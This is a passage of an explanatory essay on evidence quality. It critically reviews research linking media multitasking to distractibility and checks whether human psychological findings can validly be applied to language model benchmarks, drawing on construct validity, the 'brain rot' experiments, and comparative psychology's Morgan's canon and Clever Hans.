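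They then looked for small-study effects, the tendency of smaller studies to report larger effects. Selective publication can produce this pattern because small studies need larger effects to reach significance. A study with 15 people per group needs a d of about 0.62, while one with 400 per group needs only 0.12.

A funnel plot shows this pattern by plotting each result's effect size against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the true value and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. In this plot, many small studies had large positive effects and few had null or negative ones. Egger's test, which checks whether effect size rises with standard error, confirmed the asymmetry (p = 0.005).

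The researchers corrected for it in two ways. The first, trim-and-fill, removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the funnel is roughly symmetrical, then finds the centre of the remaining studies. It then puts the removed studies back, adds a mirror image of each one on the empty side, and averages the full set. This lowered d from 0.17 to 0.07, which was no longer significant.

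The second method fits a line through the points and extends it to a standard error of zero, which an infinitely large study would have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average d is 0.60 in studies with a standard error of 0.4 and 0.15 in those with a standard error of 0.1. The line through those two points reaches a d of zero at a standard error of zero. With the real data, the estimate was 0.001.

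The estimate of 0.001 may not be the true effect, because both corrections assume that missing studies make the funnel lopsided. Differences in method between small and large studies could also do this. One obvious possibility is that studies comparing extreme groups tend to be small and also produce a larger d from the same underlying relationship. If the correlation across everyone is 0.10, groups at least one standard deviation above and below the mean will differ by a d of about 0.31, while the usual conversion from the correlation gives a d of 0.20. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein checked whether the method of comparison made a difference and found nothing significant (p = 0.074), but with only 39 results, such a check can easily miss a real difference.

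The second method also depends heavily on the few large studies at the narrow end of the funnel. The largest had 523 young adolescents, and those who multitasked more were slightly *less* distractible on a test of ignoring the symbols next to a target. If that group was unusual, the line would be in the wrong place. Statisticians still disagree about whether either method gives a proper estimate. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein treat both as ways to find out how much the average depends on small studies, and in this case it depends on them almost entirely.

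They also argue that the spread of results looks much like what one would expect from a true effect of zero. Heavy multitaskers were more distractible in 25 of the 39 results, light multitaskers in 11, and there was no difference in three. Taken at face value, 25 to 11 is quite lopsided. A fair coin gives 25 or more heads in 36 tosses only about 1.4% of the time. The argument works only if a fair number of null and negative results are missing, which the funnel plot makes plausible but can't prove. (The results are not independent coin tosses either, because many come from the same people.)

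Wiradhany, van Vugt and Nieuwenstein (2019) ran a larger study, *Media multitasking, mind-wandering, and distractibility*, in which 261 people took the change-detection test. The main analysis included all of them rather than only the heaviest and lightest media multitaskers. Distractors made people's memory worse, as expected, but no more so for those who multitasked more. The data were about 3,700 times as probable under a model without that difference as under one with it. When the researchers compared extreme groups, as the Stanford team had done, the ratio was about 24. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is sensitive to the choice of analysis, but either value is strong evidence against the original change-detection result.

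The study has some weaknesses. Students on a research course tested 154 of the participants on their own computers, though the results matched those from the laboratory. The team also used a short questionnaire with nine media pairings instead of 144. Its scores correlate well with those of a longer version, but it could miss the habits that matter. The sample was also too small to reliably detect an effect like the one in the meta-analysis. That effect, a d of 0.17, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.085, which a study of 261 people would detect less than 40% of the time.

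### Memory, daily life and the case for a link

Much of the best evidence for a link concerns memory, which is slightly different from distractibility. In 2018, Melina Uncapher and Anthony Wagner, who was on the original Stanford team, reviewed a decade of research and concluded that, on balance, heavier multitaskers do worse in several areas of cognition. Wagner described to Stanford Report (2018) a trend towards poorer performance on simple memory tasks and discussed why it was too early to judge what that meant.

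Their conclusion drew partly on an earlier 139-person experiment by Uncapher, Wagner and a colleague. As Wiradhany and colleagues describe it, heavier multitaskers remembered fewer objects whether or not there were distractors. The correlations were 0.19 and 0.16 in two versions of the test. This finding differs from the 2009 claim. People who do worse even without distractors may have weaker memories or may be thinking about something else, but the result gives no particular reason to say that they are bad at ignoring distractors.

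The study of 261 people also tested this broader claim. It had about a 74% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, but found no significant correlation. The evidence against a link was weak here, with a Bayes factor of 2.7. Heavier multitaskers did not report more mind-wandering during the test either, although participants rarely reported any, saying they were off-task in fewer than 9% of the blocks of trials.

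Parry and le Roux (2021), in *"Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers" Ten Years On*, combined a much larger set of results, with 118 assessments from 46 studies. They included both laboratory tests and questionnaires about attention in daily life, and grouped the assessments by the ability involved. They reported effect sizes as Fisher's z, which nearly equals a correlation when effects are this small.

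| Ability | Questionnaires | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention | 0.200 | 0.133 (not significant) |
| Working memory | 0.203 | 0.182 |
| Holding back impulsive responses | 0.210 | 0.051 (not significant) |
| Ignoring distractions | no studies | 0.057 (not significant) |
| Managing and switching tasks | 0.105 | 0.015 (not significant) |
| All | 0.200 | 0.091 |

The link is clearly stronger in questionnaires than in tests. The funnel plot for the questionnaire results was symmetrical, so missing studies are less likely to explain the link there. The plot for all the laboratory tests together was again lopsided, and trim-and-fill reduced their average to a non-significant 0.032. For ignoring distractions, the closest match to the Stanford claim, the adjusted average was slightly below zero.

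Working memory is the exception. The association was significant in laboratory tests, and Egger's test showed no clear sign of small-study effects, so it deserves to be taken seriously. But the four largest samples, with between 261 and 523 people, had correlations of 0.02, 0.08, 0.19 and 0.09. Weighted by sample size, these average just under 0.10, about half the figure in the table.

The two meta-analyses also used the change-detection test to measure different things. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein scored it by how much worse people did as distractors were added. Parry and le Roux classified the test as working memory and excluded such comparisons. Where they could, they used the memory score with six distractors on the screen, which combines general memory with the ability to ignore distractors. For the students in Indonesia, the first method gives a d of −0.21, so heavy multitaskers were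 if anything less affected by distractors. The second gives a correlation of +0.53, one of the strongest in the collection, because heavy multitaskers remembered less at every level of distraction. The same students can therefore accurately be counted as evidence against a link between multitasking and distractibility in one meta-analysis and as evidence for a link between multitasking and poor memory in the other.

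Moisala and colleagues' study also supports this side of the argument. They asked 149 adolescents and young adults to attend to sentences presented to one sense, such as sight, while ignoring input to another, such as hearing. According to the figures in Parry and le Roux, heavier multitaskers were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.18 and a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.33. When people had to follow more than one stream at once, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant. The sample was large for this field, and the first result is a fair reason to suspect a link, but it explains only about 3% of the variation and is barely significant. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein had already included it among their 39 results, so it isn't new evidence against their average.

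Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Investigating the relationship between media multitasking and executive function*, a 2025 study of a military population, describes the findings on impulse control as mixed. It cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Kong and colleagues, which concluded that heavy multitaskers do worse on tests of impulse control, and other meta-analyses that found no significant association. Meta-analyses can disagree because each team decides which studies to include, which score to take from each test and how to convert it.

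### Four separate questions

"Does media multitasking make people distractible?" combines several questions, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

**Is there an association?** In questionnaires, people who report more multitasking also report more lapses of attention. For laboratory tests of distractibility, nobody has shown an association that survives correction and larger samples, though there is probably a small one for working memory. One possible reason for the questionnaire result is that the same person fills in both questionnaires, so someone who thinks of themselves as scatterbrained may score high on each. Parry and le Roux suggest another reason, which is that laboratory tests measure how well people can concentrate when they try, while questionnaires measure what they usually do, which also depends on their goals and habits. The two kinds of measure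 correlate only weakly.

A group that includes both Parry and le Roux now thinks the laboratory tests may be at fault. In *Media-Multitasking and Attentional Control*, Abrahamse, Parry and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have treated attention as a fixed capacity and measured it only once, even though a person's performance changes with motivation and fatigue. Rewards, for example, reduce switch costs. A student who doesn't try on a dull test may therefore get the same score as one who tries hard and does poorly. The group suggests raising the reward step by step until a person's switch cost stops shrinking, then checking whether that minimum is related to their MMI.

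This could explain why the results are so inconsistent. Differences in effort add noise, which tends to hide a real association. They could also produce a misleading one if heavy multitaskers care less about laboratory tests. But so far the proposal is a research agenda and adds no new evidence that an association exists. Unless researchers run the specific tests the group proposes, it would be easy to excuse every null result by saying that the participants weren't trying. The group itself sees little reason to expect multitasking to change a person's maximum capacity, since training on one attention task generally fails to improve performance on others.

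The correlation between media multitasking and attention problems is 0.20 for questionnaires. At that level, someone who multitasks more than average has about a 56% chance of also reporting more attention problems than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For laboratory tests, the corrected correlation is 0.032, and the equivalent chance is 51%. Both correlations are well below the roughly 0.30 implied by the Stanford experiments. Parry and le Roux describe even their overall association, before correction, as likely to be of minimal practical significance.

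*Media Multitasking and Cognitive, Psychological, Neural, and Learning Differences*, a 2017 research summary, describes it as unknown whether differences in cognition lead people to multitask or multitasking causes those differences. That is still unknown. As with the teenagers in Ra and colleagues' study, the influence could run in either direction, or a third factor such as poor sleep could cause both. Heavy multitaskers might also be able to concentrate well when they want to, but choose to spread their attention more widely.

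All the assessments in Parry and le Roux's meta-analysis compare multitasking and attention at a single point in time, so they can't separate these explanations. This is partly because Parry and le Roux chose to use only the first measurement from any study that followed people over time. Abrahamse and colleagues know of a few studies that followed people or tried to change their behaviour, but still consider the question of cause open. Answering it would take a trial that randomly assigns some people to multitask less and then compares their attention with that of a control group.

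Researchers broadly agree that using other media during a task makes people worse at that task while they are doing it. This is easy to confuse with a lasting effect, which would have to show up when people are not multitasking. An experiment in which students check their phones during a lecture and remember less of it doesn't show how well they will concentrate the next day with their phones switched off. Whether a lasting effect would fade if people gave up the habit is another question, and Abrahamse and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how long a trial would have to run to test this properly.

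The literature supports the claim that people who report more media multitasking also report more attention problems and may do slightly worse on some memory tests. It doesn't support the claim that media multitasking damages people's ability to ignore distractions. The immediate drop in performance from doing two things at once isn't evidence of that damage either.

### A checklist for auditing a human finding

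The same checks apply to any human finding that someone wants to use in an argument about a language model.

1. **Find the original study and write down exactly what it claims.** Note who took part, how many were in each group, and whether the researchers left out the middle of the range. Look for tests they ran but did not report in full.
2. **Look up later meta-analyses and the largest single study.** If the largest studies find much smaller effects than the average, give them more weight.
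3. **Recalculate the power of any replication using a realistic effect size.** The original effect is usually too optimistic. A small replication that finds nothing may only show that it was small.
4. **Check what happens to the average after correction for small-study effects.** Use more than one method, and treat the results as a range.
5. **Check that the studies measure the same thing.** Keep questionnaires apart from performance tests, and find out which score each meta-analysis took from each test.
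6. **Count each set of participants once.** A study and a meta-analysis that includes it are not two independent pieces of evidence.
7. **Find out whether anyone assigned the supposed cause.** If people chose their own exposure, describe the finding as an association.
8. **Find out when the researchers measured the outcome.** An effect during the activity, an effect the next day and an effect that remains after people stop are three different findings.
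9. **Write down what is left in one sentence, with an effect size and a date.** Use that sentence in the analogy in place of the original headline.

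## Checking that the human tests and the model benchmarks correspond

Even a solid human finding is evidence about a language model only if the model has taken a test of the same thing. Psychologists and AI researchers both use words such as "attention", "memory" and "narcissism" for what they measure, so readers may assume that their tests match even when they don't.

In the 2025 version of the "brain rot" paper, Xing and colleagues list RULER, a set of long-text tasks, under the heading "Memory & Multi-tasking". *ATANT v1.1* (2026), which compares tests of AI memory, points out that no RULER task involves a second conversation, an update or any stored information. The whole text stays in the model's input while it answers, so for a person RULER would be an open-book exam. It isn't much of a multitasking test either, because the model gets one text and one request.

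The mix-up over ARC in the same table probably happened because two benchmarks share that name. The science questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, not the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is a set of visual puzzles.

### What makes a test valid

In psychology, a construct is the ability or trait a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. Nobody can observe a construct such as conscientiousness directly to compare it with a questionnaire score, so in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an indirect check. Researchers write down how the construct should relate to other things they can measure, then check whether the test scores follow that pattern. Cronbach and Meehl called the pattern of expected relationships a nomological network.

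*Psychometric Validation of the Arabic Doomscrolling Scale* applies this check to a doomscrolling questionnaire. If the questionnaire works, people with high scores should also check the news often, fear missing out, have trouble controlling their social media use and be less content with their digital lives. The researchers found all of these associations among young Saudi adults. If several had been missing, that would have been a reason to doubt either the questionnaire or the theory behind it.

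Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that AI researchers should do the same before they call a benchmark a test of reasoning. They would first state how reasoning relates to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and to other abilities, such as working memory. They would then build a test for each narrow task and check that independently built tests of the same task agree. Finally, they would compare scores across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores (convergent evidence) and be unrelated to scores for abilities that the theory treats as separate, such as emotional intelligence (discriminant evidence).

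Freiesleben would take the first version of the network from human psychology, because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever the researchers intend. Freiesleben accepts that this version may not fit models, but would usually suspect the benchmarks first if the scores contradict it.

Convergent evidence is less informative for models because it is easy to find. Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if they have little else in common. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that a standard method for identifying human abilities from test scores often just recovers model size when used on benchmarks. Discriminant evidence is harder to get and therefore more informative.

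A test that is valid for people may measure something different in models. The assumption that it measures the same thing in both is called measurement invariance (*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, 2023). Psychologists check this assumption before they compare, for example, questionnaire scores from two countries. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, checked it for models that were given information about a real person and answered a personality questionnaire as that person. The models' answers mostly fell into groups resembling the five traits that the questionnaire is meant to measure. But in every comparison, the strength of the links between individual questions and traits differed from that in people, and more than half of the questions differed significantly. We therefore can't assume that a ten-point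 change in a model's agreeableness score means what it would in a person.

Zhang and Ma also distinguish two requirements for a valid test. Its scores should relate to other measures in the right way, and the right processes should produce the answers. A nomological network covers only the first requirement, so matching tests are necessary for an analogy but don't establish a shared process.

### An audit of 25 studies

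Researchers have often skipped these checks. In *Is Machine Psychology Here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) proposed seven requirements for giving human psychological tests to language models and used them to assess 25 recent studies. The studies generally lacked suitable ways to show that a test was reliable or measured the intended construct. It was also unclear how much other influences, such as test questions in the training data, had affected the scores. Many of the studies could not be reproduced. Löhn and colleagues concluded that researchers need to redefine psychological constructs for language models instead of borrowing them from human psychology.

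The audit covers only a sample of the early work, but *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It describes much of that work as "haphazard" and warns that psychological testing of models could repeat psychology's replication crisis.

One of Zhang and Ma's tests shows how a model's knowledge can interfere with what a test is meant to measure. In a classic experiment on anchoring, people see an arbitrary number and then estimate how many countries there are in Africa. Their estimates drift towards the number they saw. One model, Qwen 2.5 Max, gave the correct answer of 54 in 99.95% of cases. For this model, the test measured knowledge of geography, so the result is almost no evidence about whether arbitrary numbers influence the model when it doesn't know the answer.

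### Four traits in people and in four models

Xing and colleagues compare Llama's personality changes with a Turkish survey on doomscrolling. *Doomscrolling Scale* (Satici, Gocet Tekin and colleagues, 2022) reports that survey, in which 419 people answered questions about their doomscrolling and personality. People who doomscrolled more tended to be less agreeable, less conscientious, less extraverted and more neurotic. Each trait accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the variation in doomscrolling.

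The table compares those correlations with how much the models' scores, out of 100, changed when M1 junk (short, popular posts) replaced the control posts. The model scores in this comparison and the next come from the 2025 version of the paper. In the revision, Llama matched the survey on only the same two traits.

| Trait | Correlation with doomscrolling | Llama3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen3 4B |
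|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.21 | −8.7 | −3.6 | −1.9 | +4.3 |
| Neuroticism | +0.22 | +12.7 | −1.5 | −7.8 | +1.3 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | +4.7 | −0.5 | −6.9 | +0.7 |
| Extraversion | −0.17 | +5.4 | −1.5 | +13.5 | −4.6 |
| Directions that match | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Llama's agreeableness fell from 73 to 64.3 and its neuroticism rose from 16 to 28.7, as the survey would suggest. Its conscientiousness and extraversion also rose, opposite to the human pattern. If each direction were a coin toss, a model would match on at least two of the four traits 69% of the time. The four models together match on nine out of 16, about what chance would give. With M2 junk, which GPT-4o-mini selected for its content, Llama matches on none of the four traits and all the models together match on two out of 16. Many of these changes are tiny, so the exact counts don't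 mean much, but they don't support a human-like pattern.

Even Llama's two matches are doubtful. Its neuroticism score was 33.5 before any training on tweets. Training on control posts lowered the score to 16, while training on junk lowered it only to 28.7. The control group is the right comparison for isolating the effect of junk, but saying that junk made Llama neurotic would be misleading, because the score was still lower than before training.

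We would also expect both matches from a model that had begun to answer more carelessly. On a test with equal numbers of high-trait and low-trait options, random answers give a score of about 50. Llama's agreeableness score fell towards 50, and its neuroticism score rose towards 50. Careless answering can't explain all the changes, because conscientiousness moved away from 50 and psychopathy jumped from 33.5 to 75.7. But it is a simple explanation for the two results that look most human.

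The jump in psychopathy was the largest change in Llama's personality scores, and its narcissism score rose from 18.9 to 47. In the other three models, psychopathy rose by less than three points. The human survey measured neither trait, only the "big five" (the four in the table and openness).

The survey also doesn't measure the kind of exposure the models had. The 2025 paper describes its subject as "Internet addiction", but Satici and colleagues measured social media addiction with a separate questionnaire. Doomscrolling had a correlation of only 0.36 with scores on that questionnaire and just 0.11 with daily hours on social media. A model's exposure to tweets is much more like hours of use than like a compulsive habit. Li and Yin (2026), in *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults*, likewise treat doomscrolling as distinct from heavy or problematic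 social media use. They combined 21 studies and found that people who doomscroll more report more distress, but they rate the certainty of this evidence as very low and say it doesn't establish a cause.

Satici and colleagues expected personality to influence behaviour more than the reverse, with neurotic people more inclined to doomscroll. In the model experiment, the posts came first and the scores changed afterwards. Even if all four traits had matched, the comparison would therefore have been between what may be a cause of doomscrolling in people and an effect of the posts in models.

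### Retrieval with and without distractors

The comparison with media multitasking is more interesting because the Stanford claim predicts worse performance specifically when there are distractors. A model with a similar problem should do almost as well as the control model on a plain task, but clearly worse when the task includes irrelevant items.

RULER contains tasks that can test this. In the simplest, the text hides one "needle", such as a number attached to a key word, and the model has to report the number. The multi-key versions add rival needles with other keys. In the first of these there are only a few rivals. In the second, rivals make up the entire text. The third is the same except that long random strings replace the words and numbers. (Xing and colleagues describe this one as a search for the values of three special keys, but the 3 is only a version number. As *PolicyLong*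 (2026) explains, the model looks for one correct needle among distractors.)

These are Llama's scores after training on the control posts and after training on junk.

| Task | M1: control → junk | M2: control → junk |
|---|---|---|
| One needle, no rivals (third version) | 100 → 97.6 | 100 → 100 |
| One needle, a few rivals | 98.6 → 86.4 | 99.8 → 98.6 |
| One needle, all other text rivals | 99.2 → 74.4 | 99.6 → 99.8 |
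| The same, with long random strings | 95.6 → 35.6 | 99.4 → 96.8 |
| Several needles requested at once | 99.9 → 97.2 | 99.7 → 94.0 |
| Every value attached to one key | 83.2 → 77.8 | 94.5 → 68.6 |
| Following a chain of variables | 91.5 → 22.4 | 98.6 → 86.6 |
| Questions about a passage hidden among others (SQuAD) | 74.3 → 57.1 | 77.1 → 67.6 |
| Science questions with chain of thought, no distractors | 74.9 → 57.2 | 76.6 → 67.7 |

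The first four rows of the M1 column look a lot like the Stanford pattern. The junk-trained model still finds the needle almost every time when there are no rivals, but its score drops when there are, by 60 points in the hardest version. These rows are the best evidence in the paper for an analogy with distractibility.

But the control model scores 100 on the easiest task, so that task can't measure how much ability the junk-trained model has lost. Suppose junk training cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 40 on every retrieval task, with or without distractors. A score of 95.6% would fall to about 35%, and one of 99.2% to about 76%. A true success rate of 99.94%, which would usually appear as 100 on a test of a few hundred questions, would fall only to 97.7%. These figures are close to the results in the first, third and fourth rows. The score on the version with a few distractors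 fell less than this rule predicts, so the fit is rough, but a general loss of retrieval ability could produce most of the apparent distractor effect.

The last two rows are a fairer comparison because neither task is near the ceiling. SQuAD asks about a passage surrounded by irrelevant passages, while the science questions have no irrelevant text. The control model scored almost the same on both, and junk lowered both scores by almost the same amount (17.2 and 17.7 points with M1, and 9.5 and 8.9 points with M2). If distraction were the main problem, SQuAD scores should have fallen more. The two tests differ in other ways, so this isn't decisive, but it counts against the idea that distractors cause the model particular trouble.

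Something other than distraction also seems to contribute to the 60-point drop. The third multi-key version is harder than the second because the model has to match and copy long random strings, not because there are more rivals, since both versions consist entirely of needles. Even without rivals, the score of the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell from 98.8 to 12.6 on a single-needle task in which the answer was a long random string. Llama could still do that task, so the cause may differ between the two models.

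The pattern doesn't generalise well either. With M2 junk, Llama's scores on the distractor tasks barely changed, but its score for listing every value attached to one key dropped by 26 points. With M1 junk, Qwen2.5 7B lost less than two points on the hardest distractor task, and Qwen3 4B lost none. The task closest to multitasking, finding several needles at once, was among the least affected in Llama.

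*RULER* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tested 17 models and listed failure to ignore distractors among their common problems in long texts. None of these models had been through the "brain rot" experiment. A damaged model may fail first on tests with competing needles, whatever caused the damage.

A better test would start with a single-needle task hard enough that the control model gets about 80% right. Researchers could then add rivals while keeping text length and string type constant, and measure how much more accuracy the junk-trained model loses than the control with each addition. As with the change-detection test in people, that extra loss is more direct evidence of distractibility than the overall score.

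### Human effects with different errors

A model can pass a test of this kind and still behave quite unlike a person. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and compared their errors in each condition, as well as their overall scores, with data from human studies.

One of the tests was the N-back test, which the Stanford team had also used. In the two-back version, a lure is a letter that appeared recently but in the wrong position. Both people and models wrongly report a match more often for lures than for other letters. Checking only for that effect would miss two large differences. People reported a match for 7% of ordinary letters that matched nothing, while models did so for 33%. The models also barely distinguished real matches from lures, reporting a match only about 5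 percentage points more often for real matches, compared with 37 points for people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, the excess of false alarms was no smaller on average, though it varied widely.

In the Stroop test, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% for people and from 93% to 56% for the models when the word and the colour conflicted. The largest models came much closer to people on this test.

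The models' stated confidence was also a weaker guide to whether an answer was correct than people's confidence was. Given a correct and an incorrect answer picked at random, people were more confident in the correct one about 71% of the time and models only 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The result depends on how one measures confidence. When Hou and colleagues instead used the probabilities that the models gave to the possible answers, the models' figure was about 70%.

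Another test, designed to measure whether people know how much they know, asked for a high or low bet on each answer, and 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. One of these, Gemma3 27B, got 87% of the answers right and bet low every time. A follow-up with bets labelled A and B found that many models mostly stuck to one letter regardless of which bet it stood for, so the test had largely measured a preference for a letter.

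A test that measures memory in people did not measure it in the models. People hear a list of 16 words several times and recall as many as they can. They remember about seven after the first round and more after each repetition. The models listed 13 or 14 words in the first round and didn't improve, but they didn't need to remember the words because the list was still in their input.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether human categories such as working memory and cognitive control were useful for models. They grouped the 13 tests by category. If the categories apply to models, a model's score on one test should help predict its scores on others in the same group, beyond what its general level of performance predicts. Using the groups reduced the prediction error by about 3%, which could easily be chance, since 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. This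 result gives no support for using the human categories to name what the benchmarks measure, though other tests might still reveal these abilities in models.

An important limitation of the study is that nobody gave the text versions to people, so some of the differences may come from converting the tests to text. Hou and colleagues also didn't test closed models, which include the most capable ones. But neither limitation makes a matching effect stronger evidence, because the mismatched errors appeared on the same tests.

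A profile of results across several conditions is much better evidence than a single score. Almost any damage to a model will lower a score, so a drop is compatible with nearly every explanation. To fit a profile, an explanation must also correctly predict which scores stay the same, how large the changes are and what kinds of mistakes appear, and most explanations will fail on at least one of these.

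The mistakes on the RULER tasks could be especially useful. A distracted model should often report the value of a rival needle. A model that has trouble copying long strings should report the right value with some characters wrong, and one that has learned to be brief might stop halfway through. The 2025 paper's tables count all of these as wrong answers, but anyone with the models' responses could sort them without training anything new.

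## Interpreting behaviour without assuming a human-like mind: the rules of comparative psychology

Suppose someone does sort those wrong answers and finds that the junk-trained model mostly reported the values of rival needles, as a distracted person might. The model would then resemble a person on a well-matched test, but a quite different process could still be producing its behaviour. Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, have argued over this problem for more than a century. Their animals can't explain themselves, and people readily see human thoughts in anything that behaves a little like a person. A language model learned to explain itself from human writing, so its explanations may sound human whatever produced the behaviour.

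### Similar behaviour, different causes

The usual case for a human-like process in an animal is an argument by analogy, which Karin-D'Arcy (2005) sets out in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*. The argument is that because another species behaves the same way people do, and a certain mental process usually causes that behaviour in people, the same process causes it in the other species. The interpretive use of a human finding is the same argument with a language model in place of the other species.

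Karin-D'Arcy objects to the last step because one species can evolve a specialised ability that its relatives lack, even if they all act alike. The third step is doubtful too, since people often don't know what causes their own behaviour. In a 1997 experiment, people and two rhesus monkeys judged whether a display was dense or sparse, and they could skip a trial rather than risk a wrong answer. Both species skipped in much the same pattern. The people said they had skipped when they felt unsure, which might suggest that monkeys also keep track of their own uncertainty. Karin-D'Arcy suggests instead that both species had learned to skip displays of middling density, and that the people afterwards described this as feeling unsure. In that case, people and monkeys would share a process other than the one the people reported.

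The primatologist Frans de Waal took the opposite view, arguing that if closely related species act alike, the simplest assumption is that they also think alike. This argument relies heavily on common descent, and a language model shares no ancestors with people.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one could have produced it. Comparative psychologists still call this rule Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and eventually learned to repeat the movement. A visitor might have concluded that the dog understood latches, but Morgan could rule out that explanation because he knew how the dog had learned.

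In 1903 Morgan added that the canon does not exclude a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. In Karin-D'Arcy's example, chimpanzees follow the gaze of humans, so it is reasonable to assume that they follow one another's gaze. But the fact that people follow gaze and also understand seeing is no reason to credit chimpanzees with an understanding of seeing. Evidence about a species in one situation can support conclusions about that species in another situation, but not about a different species just because the situation is the same.

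Most researchers now read the canon as a rule of parsimony, meaning a preference for simpler explanations, but there are several ways to measure simplicity. One is to count mental processes. Another is to count evolutionary changes, and the two can conflict. Since people and chimpanzees are close relatives, it may require fewer evolutionary changes to suppose that both inherited human-like causal reasoning, although this adds a process to the chimpanzee's mind. A third way is to rank processes by sophistication, with associative learning at the bottom. An animal learns by association when it comes to link two events, such as a bell and food, or an action and its result. Morgan himself rejected the appeal to simplicity, writing that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

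The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that simplicity counts in favour of a hypothesis only when background knowledge about the particular case supports treating it that way. Simon Fitzpatrick, also a philosopher, therefore wants to drop the canon, which he sees as a blanket bias towards lower explanations. Irina Mikhalevich adds that the bias can reinforce itself. If researchers always prefer associative learning when the evidence is unclear, it will look more widespread than it is, and they may then cite its spread as a reason to prefer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reviews these objections along with a related one about "null hypotheses". In a statistical test, researchers must reject the null hypothesis before they can claim an effect, because they need to rule out chance variation. Some researchers also treat associative learning as the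 default until it is rejected, but nothing in the statistics justifies this, and the claim that an animal merely learned an association needs evidence too.

Another reading is that the canon protects against anthropomorphic bias. That bias is real. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and nearly all the viewers described the shapes as doing things like fighting and chasing. But a rule that always favours the lower explanation replaces one bias with another. It would be better to put the human-like explanation and its rivals to the same tests.

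A narrower version of the canon avoids most of these problems. Under it, researchers who already know that a species learns by association should rule out that explanation before they propose a process nobody has yet found in the species. Working scientists may already see the canon roughly this way. In a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, respondents did not appear to think the canon draws a line between associative learning and cognition.

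The narrower version also works for language models, where "higher" and "lower" have no clear meaning. Next-word training makes a model more likely to produce text like its training text, so we should expect a model trained on short posts to write shorter answers. Researchers should therefore test brevity as an explanation of Llama's falling scores before they consider distractibility. Brevity comes first because there is independent reason to expect it, not because it is simpler.

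### What Pfungst removed

Around 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and recognising playing cards. He answered by tapping a hoof. Sceptics suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans also gave correct answers when the trainer was absent, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then ran two kinds of trial that earlier observers had not, some in which the questioner did not know the answer and others in which Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans failed in both kinds. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners made these changes unintentionally, and Pfungst could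 not suppress his own even when he tried.

As long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, a horse that could count and a horse that could read faces would both tap the right number of times, so more correct answers would not have exposed the mistake. Sending the trainer away did not distinguish the two explanations, because Hans could read other questioners' faces too. Pfungst's controls worked because each removed something that face-reading needs and arithmetic doesn't. They also showed that Hans could read faces.

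*Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a similar case in AI, in which programs recognised objects in photographs as accurately as people, and sometimes more so. Many researchers concluded that the programs recognised objects in a human-like way. But the programs relied mostly on surface features such as texture, so changes to an image that no person would notice could make their accuracy collapse.

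### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Pfungst could separate two explanations because they led to different predictions when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that this method can't separate some explanations, using the example of whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know.

In the experiments they criticise, a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while someone hid food in one of two cups between them. The low-ranking chimpanzee, given a head start, often went for the food if it alone had watched the hiding, and was less likely to if its rival had watched too. It seemed to understand that a rival who hadn't seen the food wouldn't know where it was. But it could also have followed a rule about behaviour, such as "leave the food alone if this particular rival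 was facing it when it was hidden". Replacing the rival with a different dominant chimpanzee that had not watched doesn't separate these explanations, because the new rival was never facing the food and the rule would still allow the low-ranking chimpanzee to go for it.

The two explanations differ by one step:

- **Mindreading:** what the rival faced → what the rival knows → what the rival will do
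- **Behaviour reading:** what the rival faced → what the rival will do

A chimpanzee can't see what a rival knows, so it has to infer this from something observable, such as which way the rival was facing. Any animal that can use such a cue to infer what a rival knows, and then predict what the rival will do, could also predict the behaviour from the cue alone. Philosophers call the difficulty of telling these two inferences apart the logical problem. Povinelli and Vonk conclude that adding more controls of the same kind will never solve it.

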